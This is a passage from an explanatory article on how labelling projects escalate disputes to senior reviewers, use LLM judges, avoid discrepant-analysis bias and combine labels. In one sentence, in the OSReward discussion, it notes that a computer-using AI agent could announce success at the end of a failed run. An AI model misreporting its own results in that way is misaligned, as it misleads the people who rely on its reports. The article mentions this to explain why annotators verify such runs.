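| Gemini 3.5 Flash, new runs | 59% | 65% | 83% | 81% |

The original GPT-5 run had an advantage because the adjudicators had considered its flags and could add them to the reference labels. Cecil and Freedman therefore ran GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash nine more times each and scored the results against the same labels. The new runs did somewhat worse but still found about three times as many errors as one first-pass reviewer. Their precision may be understated, since some apparent false alarms may be real errors that no adjudicator saw.

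GPT-5's measured precision also depended on the reference labels. It was 90% with adjudication, but only 2% when scored solely against sections on which all first-pass reviewers agreed, because GPT-5 had flagged hundreds of sections that everyone had passed. A team that saw only the lower figure would have abandoned the model for raising too many false alarms.

But GPT-5 could not have replaced the first-pass reviewers. It passed about 173 of the escalated sections in which the doctors found errors, and most of those sections reached the doctors only because human reviewers disagreed about them.

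### Why the first pass missed so much

Lack of medical knowledge does not explain the low recall. Measured against the doctors' labels, first-pass reviewers with medical expertise caught 12% of errors, students caught 22% and AI researchers caught 37%. The ranking is uncertain because the groups labelled different sections, which were not assigned at random. Still, recall was low in all three groups, so a project would have had no reason to expect a large improvement from using more medical experts in its first pass.

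The way people worked may matter more. The students and AI researchers had to find at least one source for each answer, while the medical experts could rely on memory. Adjudicators also had an easier task than any first-pass reviewer. A first-pass reviewer had to search every section of an answer, eight on average, for errors that might not be there. An adjudicator looked at one section and could read somebody's objection to it. The specialists in *DeepFact* similarly improved once they had evidence to assess.

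Whole-answer ratings were a poor guide to errors. Higher ratings meant greater accuracy, so a perfect correlation with the share of sections containing an error would be −1, but the actual correlation was only −0.39. Most answers with three or more sections and the highest possible rating contained at least one error. When an answer had one or two sections and every section was wrong, the most common rating was "fully accurate". A rule that escalates only low-rated answers would have missed many of these errors. First-pass reviewers need to judge small pieces of text if their judgments are to determine which items senior reviewers see.

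### How far to trust the adjudicators

The adjudicators agreed with each other less than their role might suggest. Two doctors judged 114 of the sections. Both found an error in 90, both found none in 2, and they split on 22, so their raw agreement was 81%. Because about nine in ten of their labels were "error", their alpha was only 0.05. Two fact-checkers agreed on 67% of the 203 sections they shared. Doctors and fact-checkers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

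The low alpha (95% interval −0.12 to 0.27) shows that one doctor's verdict on one escalated section is an unreliable reference label. It doesn't mean that the doctors were guessing, because alpha can be low when one label dominates the sample, as it did here. The evidence that most of the pool contained errors is stronger, because two groups with different training and methods each found errors in more than 70% of it.

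The recall figure of about 20% could be too high or too low. Apart from the 35 sections with a supposed planted error, nobody checked sections that both the first-pass reviewers and GPT-5 had passed. If those unchecked sections contain errors, the true recall is lower. Cecil and Freedman chose the pool because something suggested an error, so its error rate can't be applied to chatbot answers in general.

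The study's instructions probably also make the first pass look worse than it was. First-pass reviewers were told they didn't need to verify references, while the doctors were told that citing a nonexistent publication could count as a minor error. About a fifth of the sections that doctors judged wrong had a comment about citations, so some of the errors that first-pass reviewers missed were errors they hadn't been asked to find.

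The comments also influenced the result. On first reading a section, the doctors found an error in 65% of cases. When they saw no error or wanted to do more research, they were asked to judge the section again, assuming the earlier comments were correct. This raised the total to 85%. The 65% figure is more cautious, though the doctors already knew on first reading that some reviewers had noticed issues. In 35% of cases, they found an error on first reading that would hinder the patient's actions or understanding. Nearly all of those sections had been passed by at least one reviewer or GPT-5, so some of the missed errors were serious.

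Cecil and Freedman repeated the exercise on MedExpert, a dataset of chatbot answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health. GPT-5 had flagged 65 sections that the dataset treated as correct, and doctors found errors in 51 of them (78%). The errors ranged from trivial ones, such as a claim about the use of stirrups during amniocentesis, to ones that could have caused harm, such as a claim about how much bleeding is normal afterwards. Doctors also reviewed 59 sections where the dataset recorded an error that GPT-5 had missed, and confirmed the error in 32. Cecil and Freedman warn that they used a broader definition of error than MedExpert's creators, so these figures don't measure how well the original experts did the task they were given.

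### Checking only one kind of disagreement

Looking at disagreements in both directions, as in that MedExpert exercise, avoids a mistake that medical laboratories argued about in the 1990s. New tests for chlamydia amplified the bacterium's genetic material and could detect infections missed by the older method of growing the bacteria in culture. When a specimen was positive on the new test but negative in culture, it was unclear which result was wrong.

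Laboratories often responded with a procedure called discrepant analysis. Each specimen gets the new test and a comparison test, and a further test settles any disagreement, as Lipman and Astles (1998) explain in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*. This is like the usual rule for escalating items to senior reviewers, but with tests instead of people. In the chlamydia studies that Green, Black and Johnson discuss, laboratories retested specimens that were positive on the new test and negative in culture. If the retest confirmed the positive result, they reclassified the specimen as infected. They then recalculated the new test's accuracy.

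Each specimen reclassified in this way counts as a success for the new test instead of an apparent failure. Specimens that were negative on both tests get no further check, so infections that both missed never count against the new one. Cheng, Macaluso and colleagues (2001) warned in *Relative Accuracy of Nucleic Acid Amplification Tests and Culture in Detecting Chlamydia* that this might bias published accuracy figures.

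Defenders of the procedure claimed that its estimates of specificity, the share of uninfected people a test correctly clears, were usually less biased than estimates based on culture alone. Hadgu (2001), in *Discrepant analysis*, disputed that claim and called the method unscientific. Both sides have a point when it comes to data labeling. Resolving disagreements often improves the labels, as in the 1,000-answer example, where it found 70 real errors. The problem arises when a team uses the improved labels to grade the reviewer or model whose objections determined which items were rechecked.

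*Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (Wang and Sang, 2026) shows how large the effect can be. It examines language models that call software tools, for example to test a piece of code. Sometimes the software between the model and the tool doesn't recognise a call, so the model appears not to have made one. Wang and Sang wrote a simple classifier to find these unrecognised calls in the models' raw output, then needed to know how often it was right.

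An annotator labelled 98 outputs without seeing the classifier's verdicts. The classifier had marked 40 of them as calls, and the annotator agreed on 28, giving the classifier a precision of 0.700. The two disagreed on 13 outputs in total. The researchers showed the annotator those 13 again with the relevant passage highlighted, and the annotator changed 10 labels, all to match the classifier's verdicts. This raised the classifier's precision to 0.950.

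Many of those changes were probably right. Most of the disputed calls were in the middle of a long output, after a block of code, and the annotator had stopped reading too soon. But nobody re-examined the 85 outputs on which the annotator and the classifier agreed, so agreement could only go up. Even deciding the 13 disagreements by coin toss would have raised it from 87% to about 93%.

Wang and Sang noticed the problem and started again. A second annotator saw the full outputs but none of the earlier labels, and by this annotator's labels the classifier's precision was 0.975. Following a rule fixed beforehand, Wang and Sang then sent a third person all 15 outputs on which the two annotators and the classifier did not all agree. This time the decision went against the classifier on 6 of the 15, and precision was 0.900.

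| How the labels were settled | Classifier's precision |
|---|---|
| First annotator alone | 0.700 |
| Recheck only where the first annotator and classifier disagreed | 0.950 |
| Second annotator alone | 0.975 |
| Recheck wherever any of the three disagreed | 0.900 |

The last figure is the most credible, because under the rule the adjudicator could side with or against the classifier. It is still a little uncertain, since nobody rechecked the 83 unanimous outputs and 40 positive cases are few. The choice affects the study's main count. For the largest model, the classifier found 80 unrecognised calls in 100 outputs. A precision of 0.900 reduces that to about 72, while 0.950 would have left 76.

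One way medical researchers have tried to avoid the bias is to use a stricter standard that counts a person as infected only when at least two of four comparison tests are positive. But *Evaluation of screening tests for detecting Chlamydia trachomatis* (2012) examines a bias associated with that rule too, so a majority vote among several tests does not fully solve the problem.

Another option is to publish the two results separately. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, a study of a test for infected joints, investigated the specimens on which the test and the comparison method differed, and reported the findings without changing the original accuracy figures. A team testing an LLM judge can likewise report the judge's score against the original labels, and then what the seniors found when they reviewed the disagreements.

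Cheng and colleagues recommend relative measures, which are less prone to this bias. If an LLM judge finds 142 real errors and a first-pass reviewer finds 71 in the same answers, the judge found twice as many, regardless of how many errors both missed. So in MDHJudgments, the size of the gap between GPT-5 and the first-pass reviewers is more trustworthy than either recall figure, although the broader definition of error still affects it.

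The same caution applies to senior reviewers' accuracy. Ringham, Alonzo and colleagues (2010), in *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased*, studied cancer screening in which patients take a second test only if the first is negative. The second test's accuracy is therefore measured only on patients who tested negative on the first, and may differ from its accuracy on all patients. In a labelling project, a senior reviewer who is right on 80% of disputed items might be much more or less accurate on the items she never sees.

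### Spending a fixed number of senior judgments

A project with several triggers can easily escalate more items than its seniors have time to judge. *ACT as Human* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to spend a fixed budget on the items most likely to be mislabeled. A language model labels everything in place of the first-pass reviewers. Another model, called the criticizer, reads each item with its label and estimates the probability that the label is wrong. People then review as many suspicious items as the budget allows, and their labels replace the machine's.

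The estimates can be used to select items in different ways. Suppose there are 1,000 labels, the estimated error probabilities add up to 200, and people can review 100 items.

- **Normalization** gives each item a chance of review in proportion to its estimated error: (budget × item's estimate) ÷ sum of all estimates. An item with an estimate of 0.8 has a chance of 100 × 0.8 ÷ 200, or 40%. An item with an estimate of 0.02 has a chance of 1%.
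- **Thresholding** sends up the 100 items with the highest estimates and no others.
- **Exponential weighting** uses an S-shaped curve between these extremes, so that the most suspicious items are almost certain to go up and the least suspicious almost never do.

Lin and colleagues tried the method on six datasets of images, short texts and radiology questions, with GPT-4o as both labeller and criticizer. They trained a small model on the resulting labels and compared it with one trained entirely on human labels. People reviewed between 10% and 34% of the items. The gap in accuracy was 0.08 to 3.28 percentage points with the better of thresholding and exponential weighting, and 2.86 to 10.15 points with machine labels alone.

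Part of that gain came from changing the training method to give more weight to reviewed items that had only a small chance of selection. Normalization worked badly with this method when the budget was small. On photographs of cars, where people reviewed about 10% of items, accuracy fell to 11.5%, compared with 86.0% for thresholding and 87.9% for all-human labels. Many reviewed items had only a tiny chance of selection, so a few received very large weights. Lin and colleagues recommend thresholding because it performs about as well as exponential weighting and is easier to set up.

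They also found that the criticizer usually caught errors best when it was a different model from the labeller, although GPT-4o was nearly as good at checking its own work on most datasets. Asking the criticizer to reason step by step before giving its estimate generally helped. They recommend having people label a small test set, then using the most accurate model as the labeller and the runner-up as the criticizer.

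The savings may be smaller in a real project. Lin and colleagues set each budget equal to the labelling model's error rate, which they knew because they already had human labels for every item. They also treated those labels as correct, which is reasonable for photographs of cars but would be risky for medical answers, given the doctors' disagreements in MDHJudgments. All six tasks involved choosing from a fixed set of answers, and the models date from 2024. Newer models would probably label and criticize better, though the labeller and criticizer may still share mistakes that neither can detect.

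Thresholding also shares a weakness with escalation on disagreement. Nobody reviews the items below the threshold, so a team can't tell how many errors remain there. Part of the budget should therefore go to a random sample of the items that the machine rates as safe. With 240 senior judgments for the 1,000 chatbot answers, a team could use 100 on the disputed answers, 80 on the passed answers that an LLM judge rates most likely to be wrong, and 60 on a random sample of the rest. Eighty passed answers chosen at random would contain about eight errors. If the judge's 80 contain forty, its selections are worth reviewing, and the random 60 give a rough estimate of how many errors it has missed.

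## How senior reviewers settle a label

Before a disputed item reaches a senior reviewer, the project decides whether she will see only the item or also the labels and comments that caused the dispute. It also decides whether she works alone, what she must write down and whether she may decline to give a label. Each of these choices can affect her answer.

*Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues, 2026) describes one such procedure. It produced reference labels for testing an AI system that answers questions about people with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, by searching years of hospital records. Two oncologists independently answered each of 500 questions, such as whether a patient was currently taking a particular drug. Each question had a cut-off date, and the oncologists had to ignore later documents.

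When the two answers differed, a senior haematologist opened the same records with the same cut-off date. The screen showed both answers side by side, along with the oncologists' comments and any documents they had marked as evidence. The haematologist could accept either answer, enter a different one or abstain. If one oncologist had answered and the other had abstained, the haematologist checked the answer against the records instead of accepting it by default.

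### Whether to show the earlier labels

Earlier labels and comments can point to something a senior reviewer would otherwise miss. The typical myeloma patient at Moll and colleagues' hospital had 55 documents, so it helps the reviewer to know which one an oncologist relied on.

But comments can also persuade a senior reviewer who has found no evidence herself. Cecil and Freedman's doctors, for example, reported more errors once they had to assume that the earlier comments were correct. The doctors may have overlooked some of these extra errors before and accepted others out of deference, but we can't tell from the totals how many were of each kind.

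A label can influence people even without a comment. In an experiment in Beck's dissertation, people checked labels presented as the work of an AI. Those more sceptical of AI were more accurate. People were also less likely to correct a label when they had to supply the right value to report an error. The participants were ordinary annotators, but a senior reviewer with a long queue has the same reason to let a doubtful label stand. One precaution is to let the reviewer reject a label with one click and supply the correct one in a separate step.

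One compromise is to have the senior reviewer judge each item twice:

1. She reads the item and the guideline without the earlier labels, and records a provisional label.
2. She sees the first-pass labels and reasons, in random order and without names.
3. She checks any evidence they cite, then keeps or changes her label.
4. She records the final label, the rule or source that supports it, and whatever changed her mind.

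Suppose a senior reviewer provisionally marks a reply about blood pressure "unsafe", then reads a comment that its last line gives the number of an all-night poison helpline. If the line is there, she has a good reason to change her label. A comment saying only that the reply seemed fine would not be a good reason. The team can also use her provisional labels to see how often comments change her mind and in which direction.

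Having the senior reviewer write down her own label before she sees the others takes longer, and it can bias her too, because people can be reluctant to abandon an answer they have written down. On long items the extra time may be too expensive. A team could then show her where the dispute lies without showing either label, although highlighting a passage still suggests that something is wrong with it. The team can measure the influence of comments directly by mixing in a few false objections to passages it knows are sound. If she accepts many of them, she is letting comments persuade her without good evidence.

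Screen layout can also affect how people label. Beck found that people labelled hate speech differently when two classification questions appeared on one screen than when each had its own. A team that plans to show a senior reviewer the item, both labels and the form for her reasons on one screen should therefore try other layouts first.

### Working alone or together

A single adjudicator is relatively cheap and can apply one interpretation throughout, but nobody else will notice her mistakes. A second senior reviewer can catch oversights but doubles the cost, and the more confident of the two may simply win the argument.

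In *EditScore*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether discussion makes judgments more consistent. They were building a reward model for image editing and needed people to rank five edited versions of a picture. Two experts looked at the images together, discussed any flaws and agreed on a ranking, with ties where the quality was similar. For the test, four experts each ranked a set of samples alone, and eight experts ranked the same samples in four pairs. The table shows how often all four individuals, or all four pairs, gave the same result.

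| What they judged | Four individuals | Four pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Following the instruction | 90.3% | 93.3% |
| Leaving the rest of the image unchanged | 82.9% | 95.0% |
| Overall quality | 79.1% | 90.3% |

Luo and colleagues compared each pair's ranking with the rankings of other pairs, which had not discussed the images with them. This avoids a problem with the discussion figures from Thomas and colleagues, which showed agreement rising between two people who had just talked to each other. If the more forceful person had decided every discussion, each pair's ranking would have been that person's, and pairs would probably have agreed with each other no more often than individuals did.

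The improvement may not come from talking, however. Each pair combined two opinions, which makes results more stable even without discussion. A fairer comparison would have been between the pairs and the averaged rankings of two people who ranked the images separately. The test also measured agreement instead of accuracy. Luo and colleagues report that the average pair matched the majority vote more often than the average individual did, but that vote included the pairs' own rankings.

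The largest gain was in judging whether the rest of the image had stayed the same. Luo and colleagues attribute this to small background distortions that one person easily overlooks. That is plausible, because a second reviewer helps most when the answer is visible. For overall quality, it is harder to tell whether the pairs found more flaws or just moderated each other's preferences.

Discussion can also come after independent labelling. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) used this order in *CHEEMS* to build a Chinese-language benchmark for reward models. Two annotators worked independently and had to reach 90% agreement. When they differed, they discussed the case, arguing from the guideline instead of their personal judgment. If they still couldn't agree, the case went to the data delivery team, then the data operations team and finally the algorithm's developers.

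This escalation process saves the developers' time for cases that nobody else can resolve. It also suits questions about what the company wants, since the developers can say what their model should prefer. They are a worse choice for questions of fact, because a developer may know less about a subject such as medicine than the annotators do. Wen and colleagues refined the process over more than six months of use, which is some evidence that it is workable but not that each step improves the labels.

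The delivery team then verified 30% of the settled labels, the operations team independently verified another 30%, and researchers validated the result. A later team could reject a label that an earlier one had approved. People who check existing labels may be tempted to approve everything, so Wen and colleagues mixed in items with known answers.

In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked annotators to write more in the first pass. The annotators judged whether an AI agent, operating a computer by clicking and typing, had completed its task in each run. Some runs had 100 steps, and the agent could announce success at the end of a failed run. Three annotators independently replayed each run, chose a verdict and wrote down their reasons. They had to read every screenshot, thought and action.

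All the annotators agreed on 75% of the 1,128 runs. Two senior reviewers examined and discussed each of the other 282 before issuing a verdict. Sun and colleagues say that written reasons discourage snap judgments and give the senior reviewers something concrete to assess. But a senior reviewer may side with a fluent writer over someone who saw the problem but explained it badly, so each reason should name a step or passage that the senior reviewer can check. Wen and colleagues similarly required annotators to highlight the faulty part of a response.

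The labelling, the senior review and a later check of the hardest runs took about 800 hours in total, or roughly 43 minutes per run.

| Project | First pass | Who settles a dispute | If no single answer emerges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Two experts together | The same two experts, by discussion | They can declare a tie |
| Wen and colleagues | Two annotators separately | The annotators, then two data teams, then developers | Contradictory rankings become ties |
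| Sun and colleagues | Three annotators separately, with reasons | Two senior reviewers, by discussion | They can discard the run |
| Moll and colleagues | Two oncologists separately | One senior haematologist | The question is left out |

Of these four, only Luo and colleagues compared their procedure with an alternative. There is still a good reason to collect independent labels before any discussion. If two people talk first, the project has no record of what each would have said alone and can't measure how often they would have disagreed.

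Adjudicators do not always need to be experts, as Beck's carbon-dioxide pipeline showed. If checking a figure against a document will settle the dispute, a careful reader with enough time is a better choice than a hurried specialist.

### When an item cannot be settled

A senior reviewer who must always choose a label will sometimes guess, and her guess becomes a reference label in the dataset. Sun and colleagues' senior reviewers could discard a run that still had quality problems, and the project dropped 109 of its 1,128 runs. Moll and colleagues left out 31 of their 500 questions. Both oncologists had abstained on 29 of these, so those questions never reached the haematologist, who abstained on the other two.

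Leaving such items out makes the remaining labels more trustworthy, but it can also make the data unrealistically easy. People will still ask the myeloma system questions that the records can't answer, and a good system should recognise them. Moll and colleagues tested it only on the 469 questions with an agreed answer, so the results don't show whether it would have abstained on the other 31.

A tie is another way to record an unresolved ranking. Different annotators in Wen and colleagues' project compared overlapping groups of responses, so their preferences could form a loop, with A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. The researchers' algorithm treats every response in a loop as equally good. About a fifth of the human judgments conflicted with the resulting rankings. A tie makes sense if the three responses are close in quality, but one careless comparison can also create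 a loop, and the algorithm then discards two correct judgments along with the mistake.

A senior reviewer who marks an item "cannot be settled" should give a reason, just as she would for any other label. Evidence may be missing, the item may be damaged, or the guideline may not cover the case. She should not use the label just to clear her queue. If the missing evidence turns up or someone fixes the guideline, the team can use the recorded reasons to find the affected items and label them.

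### How often senior reviewers are wrong

Projects seldom check labels that a senior reviewer has already settled, but two of these studies give an idea of the error rate. Sun and colleagues had 373 runs reviewed again to build a harder version of their test, made up mostly of runs on which annotators had disagreed. The reviewers found 18 wrong labels, or about 5%, even though three annotators and, for the disputed runs, two senior reviewers had already examined them. Since the new review followed the same process, it may have repeated some of the earlier mistakes.

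In the myeloma study, the haematologist later examined 115 questions on which the AI system's answer didn't fully match the reference label. In 11 of these, the system was right and the reference label was wrong. In another 39, the records supported both answers. The 11 errors are a minimum, because the haematologist didn't recheck questions where the system and the reference label agreed. The published figures don't show how many of the 11 came from adjudication and how many from two oncologists agreeing on a wrong answer.

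These checks assume that careful people can recognise a wrong label. The low agreement between adjudicators in MDHJudgments is a reason to doubt this for medical answers, and a study of psychiatrists is a stronger reason.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 chatbot responses

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot responses. The researchers had written messages from imaginary users with problems such as depression, psychosis and addiction, and four language models had answered them. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together reviewing the rating scales and discussing practice examples. Each then rated every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it.

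The three psychiatrists agreed very little. The intraclass correlation for a single rating ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, depending on the factor. Averaging their ratings raised the reliability to between 0.223 and 0.556, which is still too low for a label used to decide whether a reply is safe.

Jafari and colleagues emphasise that disagreement was worst on the most dangerous topics. On a five-point scale, the three psychiatrists' ratings of responses to suicidal thoughts were on average 0.60 points from the centre of their scores. The figure was marginally higher for hallucinations, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), where they agreed most. The serious topics did divide the psychiatrists more, but the gap between the most and least disputed topics was only 0.14 points, so the low agreement was not confined to a few of them.

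In interviews after the rating, each psychiatrist described a different approach:

- Psychiatrist A asked first whether a response could hurt someone, and was lenient towards responses that were safe but not very helpful.
- Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, so a safe reply that was cold enough to end the conversation was a failure.
- Psychiatrist C stressed the user's culture and circumstances, which a chatbot can't know, and was the strictest of the three overall.

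The three disagreed most about "boundaries", the factor that covers whether a response makes its limits clear. C gave a high score only if the response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional. A was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. As a result, C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, while A gave scores of 3, 4 and 5. Averaging a 4 from A and a 2 from C would give a 3, which neither of them thought was the right score.

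Jafari and colleagues conclude that adjudication can't resolve such disagreements, and give three reasons. The psychiatrists had already practised together, and longer practice might only have taught them to conform. They disagreed because their clinical outlooks differed, so adjudication would force some of them to abandon a defensible position. Adjudication also assumes a correct answer, but one psychiatrist observed that "there's no blood test for a good response".

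The interviews are good evidence that A and C had different standards for boundaries. C's scores make sense once the rule is known, and carelessness is unlikely to have produced the same score 332 times. The explanation is less certain for the other factors. The psychiatrists described their general outlooks after they had finished rating, and people's accounts of their ratings can be more coherent than the ratings themselves. Each psychiatrist also rated every response only once, so there is no way to tell how much their scores would have varied from week to week.

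Some of the statistics are less striking than they look. The boundaries ratings had a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.203. A negative alpha can mean that the psychiatrists ranked the responses in opposite orders, but it can also result from a constant gap between a lenient rater and a strict one. Jafari and colleagues also report that when A gave a 4, C gave a 2 in 96% of cases, but this adds little because C gave a 2 to 92% of all responses.

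A better rubric could probably have removed part of the disagreement. C's and A's standards are easy to turn into questions, such as "Does the response say that it comes from an AI?" and "Does it suggest professional help?" The psychiatrists would probably have agreed on most answers. They would still have disagreed about whether a response must say that it comes from an AI, but a company can decide that for its own product. In Coyne's terms, this is extension, because the senior reviewer applies the company's standard without ruling on which psychiatrist is right.

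The messages also gave few details about the user. Psychiatrist B said that raters had to imagine who was receiving a response and might imagine different people. A revised task could state the user's age, living situation and access to care. The psychiatrists would then no longer rate the same response with different patients in mind, though their three outlooks would still differ.

Jafari and colleagues present their result as proof that such disagreement exists, and ask others to repeat the study. With only three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, it can't show how common the disagreement is. They also argue that adjudication would fail, but they didn't test it. Their argument is persuasive if the team wants to know which response is clinically best, but weaker if the team only needs its chatbot to behave consistently, since an adjudicator can provide that consistency by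 openly choosing a standard. It would still be wrong to describe the adjudicator's choice as the experts' consensus.

Jafari and colleagues recommend measuring agreement on each factor separately before deciding how to combine the ratings. They also recommend asking experts to state their clinical outlook before they begin rating. If the chatbot has a known purpose, such as supporting a crisis hotline, the team can give more weight to experts whose outlook suits that purpose. For a general-purpose chatbot, no single outlook will suit every user.

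### Disputes over the myeloma records

The myeloma study suggests a much more favourable view of adjudication. The haematologist settled 143 disputes and recorded the type of each disagreement.

| What the dispute was about | Disputes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The same answer in different words or formats | 56 | 39.2% |
| An error that would not affect a clinical decision | 52 | 36.4% |
| Different conclusions that would lead to different care | 12 | 8.4% |
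| An ambiguous question or record | 10 | 7.0% |
| Only one oncologist had answered | 8 | 5.6% |
| The same answer at different levels of detail | 5 | 3.5% |

Only 12 disputes were clinically significant, while 61 (43%) were about wording or detail. A stricter answer form, or software that recognises two names for the same drug, might have resolved many of those 61 without the haematologist. The 52 harmless errors still needed correcting because a model trained on a wrong date, for example, learns something false even if the error doesn't change a patient's treatment.

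The results differ from the psychiatrists' largely because the questions were different. Whether a patient was taking a drug on a certain day is a matter of fact that the records usually answer, but no document shows whether a chatbot was empathetic enough. The two results also measure different things, since 8.4% is a share of disputes and the psychiatrists' correlations cover all their ratings. The oncologists didn't always agree either, with a kappa of 0.69 on questions that needed a single document and 0.57 on questions that required weighing several kinds of evidence against formal criteria.

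Another reason for caution is that the same haematologist drafted the questions, trained the oncologists, settled every dispute and decided which disputes mattered. Moll and colleagues acknowledge that nobody independently reviewed those decisions. They had another oncologist repeat the haematologist's later classification of 46 of the AI system's mismatches, and the two reached a kappa of 0.67 across six categories. This suggests doctors can apply such categories fairly consistently, but it doesn't test the decisions about the original disputes.

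### Sorting disputes by cause

A team can learn more from its disputes if senior reviewers record why each one arose. The reviewer should first check that the two answers really differ, since in many of the myeloma study's disputes they did not. She can then look for four causes, in this order.

| Cause | How to recognise it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | A reviewer withdraws the label after looking at the relevant passage again | Correct the label |
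| Missing knowledge | A reliable source or a specialist's explanation settles the question | Correct the label and send similar items to people who know the subject |
| Unclear rule | Both reviewers can defend their labels from the guideline | Have someone with authority choose a reading, rewrite the rule and recheck earlier items |
| Difference of value | The reviewers agree on the facts and on what the rule says, but want different outcomes | Keep both judgments, or choose one openly as policy |

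The blood-pressure reply could produce all four. One reviewer might have overlooked the words "in the morning". Another might wrongly believe that a double dose of any blood-pressure tablet is harmless. Two others could disagree about what "urgent" means because the guideline doesn't define it. Even with perfect information, one person might want the chatbot to send every worried user to emergency care, while another fears that people will ignore it if it raises the alarm too often.

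The checks that take the least work come first. A careful non-expert can point to a passage in seconds. Looking up a dose takes longer, and rewriting a guideline may affect thousands of labels. The order also helps keep reviewers from blaming a clash of values too quickly, because almost any dispute can look like one before someone has read the text closely. A dispute that remains after the other checks is probably about values, though a vague rule may still be part of the cause. The psychiatrists' dispute over boundaries involved both, since the rubric let each of them apply a private standard and they also disagreed about which standard was right.

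If the reviewers do want different things, keeping both judgments, for example in a soft label, preserves their disagreement. A company that needs one behaviour can choose a side instead, but it should record that the label reflects its own choice. Otherwise a later reader will assume that the overruled reviewer made a mistake.

Senior reviewers may also be tempted to call a disagreement a slip, because they can then overrule it without further argument. One safeguard is to have annotators later judge all the labels and reasons blind, including their own, as they did for VariErr NLI, the set of sentence pairs that Chew and colleagues analysed. A label is probably an error if the person who gave it rejects both the label and the reason, but it may be a legitimate reading if they stand by it, even though others chose differently.

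This method can find errors that the usual escalation rule would miss because the labels agree. Suppose two reviewers both mark the blood-pressure reply "safe". One writes that it tells the daughter to call an ambulance, and the other writes that a pharmacist is a professional who can help. On a second reading, the first reviewer should notice that the reply never mentions an ambulance. The second may well stand by the label, which would leave a question about the labeling rule itself.

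The method works less well when reviewers lack the relevant knowledge. A reviewer who believes that a double dose is harmless will probably still believe it two months later, so the team still needs a pharmacist or a reference work. Some people also accept almost any plausible reason, which makes errors look like legitimate readings. The method is also slow. If four people each write a reason for an item and then judge all four, the item needs sixteen further judgments. A team could reserve the full procedure for a sample of items and, for everyday disputes, ask the overruled reviewer whether the first label was a mistake.

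## Turning both layers into training labels

After adjudication, the blood-pressure reply may have three judgments, one "safe" and one "unsafe" from the first pass and one "unsafe" from the senior reviewer. A team can turn these into a training target in six main ways.

| Option | What it assumes | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| The senior label replaces the others | The senior reviewer is right, or has the authority to decide | The first-pass views, unless the team stores them |
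| Majority vote | Each reviewer is usually right, and their mistakes are unrelated | Minority views, and errors that most people miss |
| Votes weighted by reliability | Each item has one right answer, and the team can estimate who is reliable | Sincere views that differ from the rest, which count as mistakes |
| Soft label | The probability means something definite | A clear decision |
| Separate targets for reaction and interpretation | Reviewers answered separate questions | A single score, until somebody combines the answers |
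| Dropping disputed items | The model can learn enough from the easy items | Many of the hardest items |

When the company wrote the labeling rule, the obvious choice is to replace the other labels with the senior one. But under the usual escalation rule, only disputed items have a senior label. In the example of 1,000 chatbot answers, the audit's figures imply that about 90 of the 900 agreed labels are wrong (86 missed errors and 4 false alarms). If a team records the source of each label, it can at least treat senior labels and agreed labels differently in training.

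Majority voting can reduce the share of errors caught in this example. Each first-pass reviewer catches about 37% of errors. If the team added a third reviewer of the same quality and their mistakes were independent, a majority of the three would catch only 31%, because two reviewers would have to flag an error for it to count. Condorcet's argument applies in reverse here, since each reviewer is more likely to miss an error than to find it.

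Dropping the 100 disputed answers would remove a tenth of the data and over a third of the estimated errors (70 of 192). The remaining labels would be no cleaner, because the 90 wrong ones are all among the answers the reviewers agreed on.

With separate targets, the model learns to predict both how readers take the tone of the blood-pressure reply and whether the reply breaks the rule about urgent help. The senior reviewer can then correct the second target without changing the first, but only if the team asked both questions.

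### The Dawid–Skene method

To weight votes by reliability, a team needs to know how often each reviewer is wrong, which seems to require the right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way to estimate both together. They were working on patient records, where a recorded answer may be wrong and the true one isn't available. Applied to labelling, their method has four steps:

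1. **Guess the labels.** A common starting point is the share of votes. If two of three reviewers flag an answer, its probability of containing an error starts at 0.67.
2. **Estimate each reviewer's error rates**, treating the guesses as true. For each true category, work out how often the reviewer gave each label. The resulting table is the reviewer's confusion matrix. Estimate how common each category is, too.
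3. **Re-estimate the labels.** For each possible category of an item, multiply how common the category is by the probability that each reviewer would give the label she gave if that category were the true one. Then scale the results so that they add up to 1.
4. **Repeat** steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose one of several reviewers flags answers at random. His flags affect the first guesses, but step 2 shows that they match those guesses little better than chance, so they count for less in the next round. *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) points out that the third step is a weighted vote, because taking logarithms turns its formula into a sum of scores. The scores can differ by category, so a reviewer who rarely raises false alarms but misses many errors gets a high weight when she flags something and a low one when she doesn't.

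The method assumes that reviewers' answers are independent given an item's true label. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this assumption a simplified version of reality, but a very useful one. *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018) defends this kind of assumption for online crowds because the workers generally don't know each other and so don't influence each other. But reviewers who don't copy each other can still make the same mistake if they believe the same confidently stated falsehood.

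When only two reviewers label each item, the method also can't determine how many errors there are or how accurate the reviewers are without more information. The 1,000 answers produced 40 double flags, 100 single flags and 860 with none. These counts would fit a set with about 200 errors and two reviewers who each catch 44% of them and never flag a sound answer. They would fit equally well if there were about 73 errors and each reviewer caught 73% of them and wrongly flagged 4% of sound answers. In principle, a third reviewer adds just enough information to settle this, and senior labels are another source.

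*Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used senior-style labels in this way. Two language models classified evidence of AI use in software projects, and 400 human labels supplied the starting estimates of how often each model confused one category with another. The method then produced a probability for every item. It assumed that the two models made independent mistakes, which is doubtful because they may have learned from similar text.

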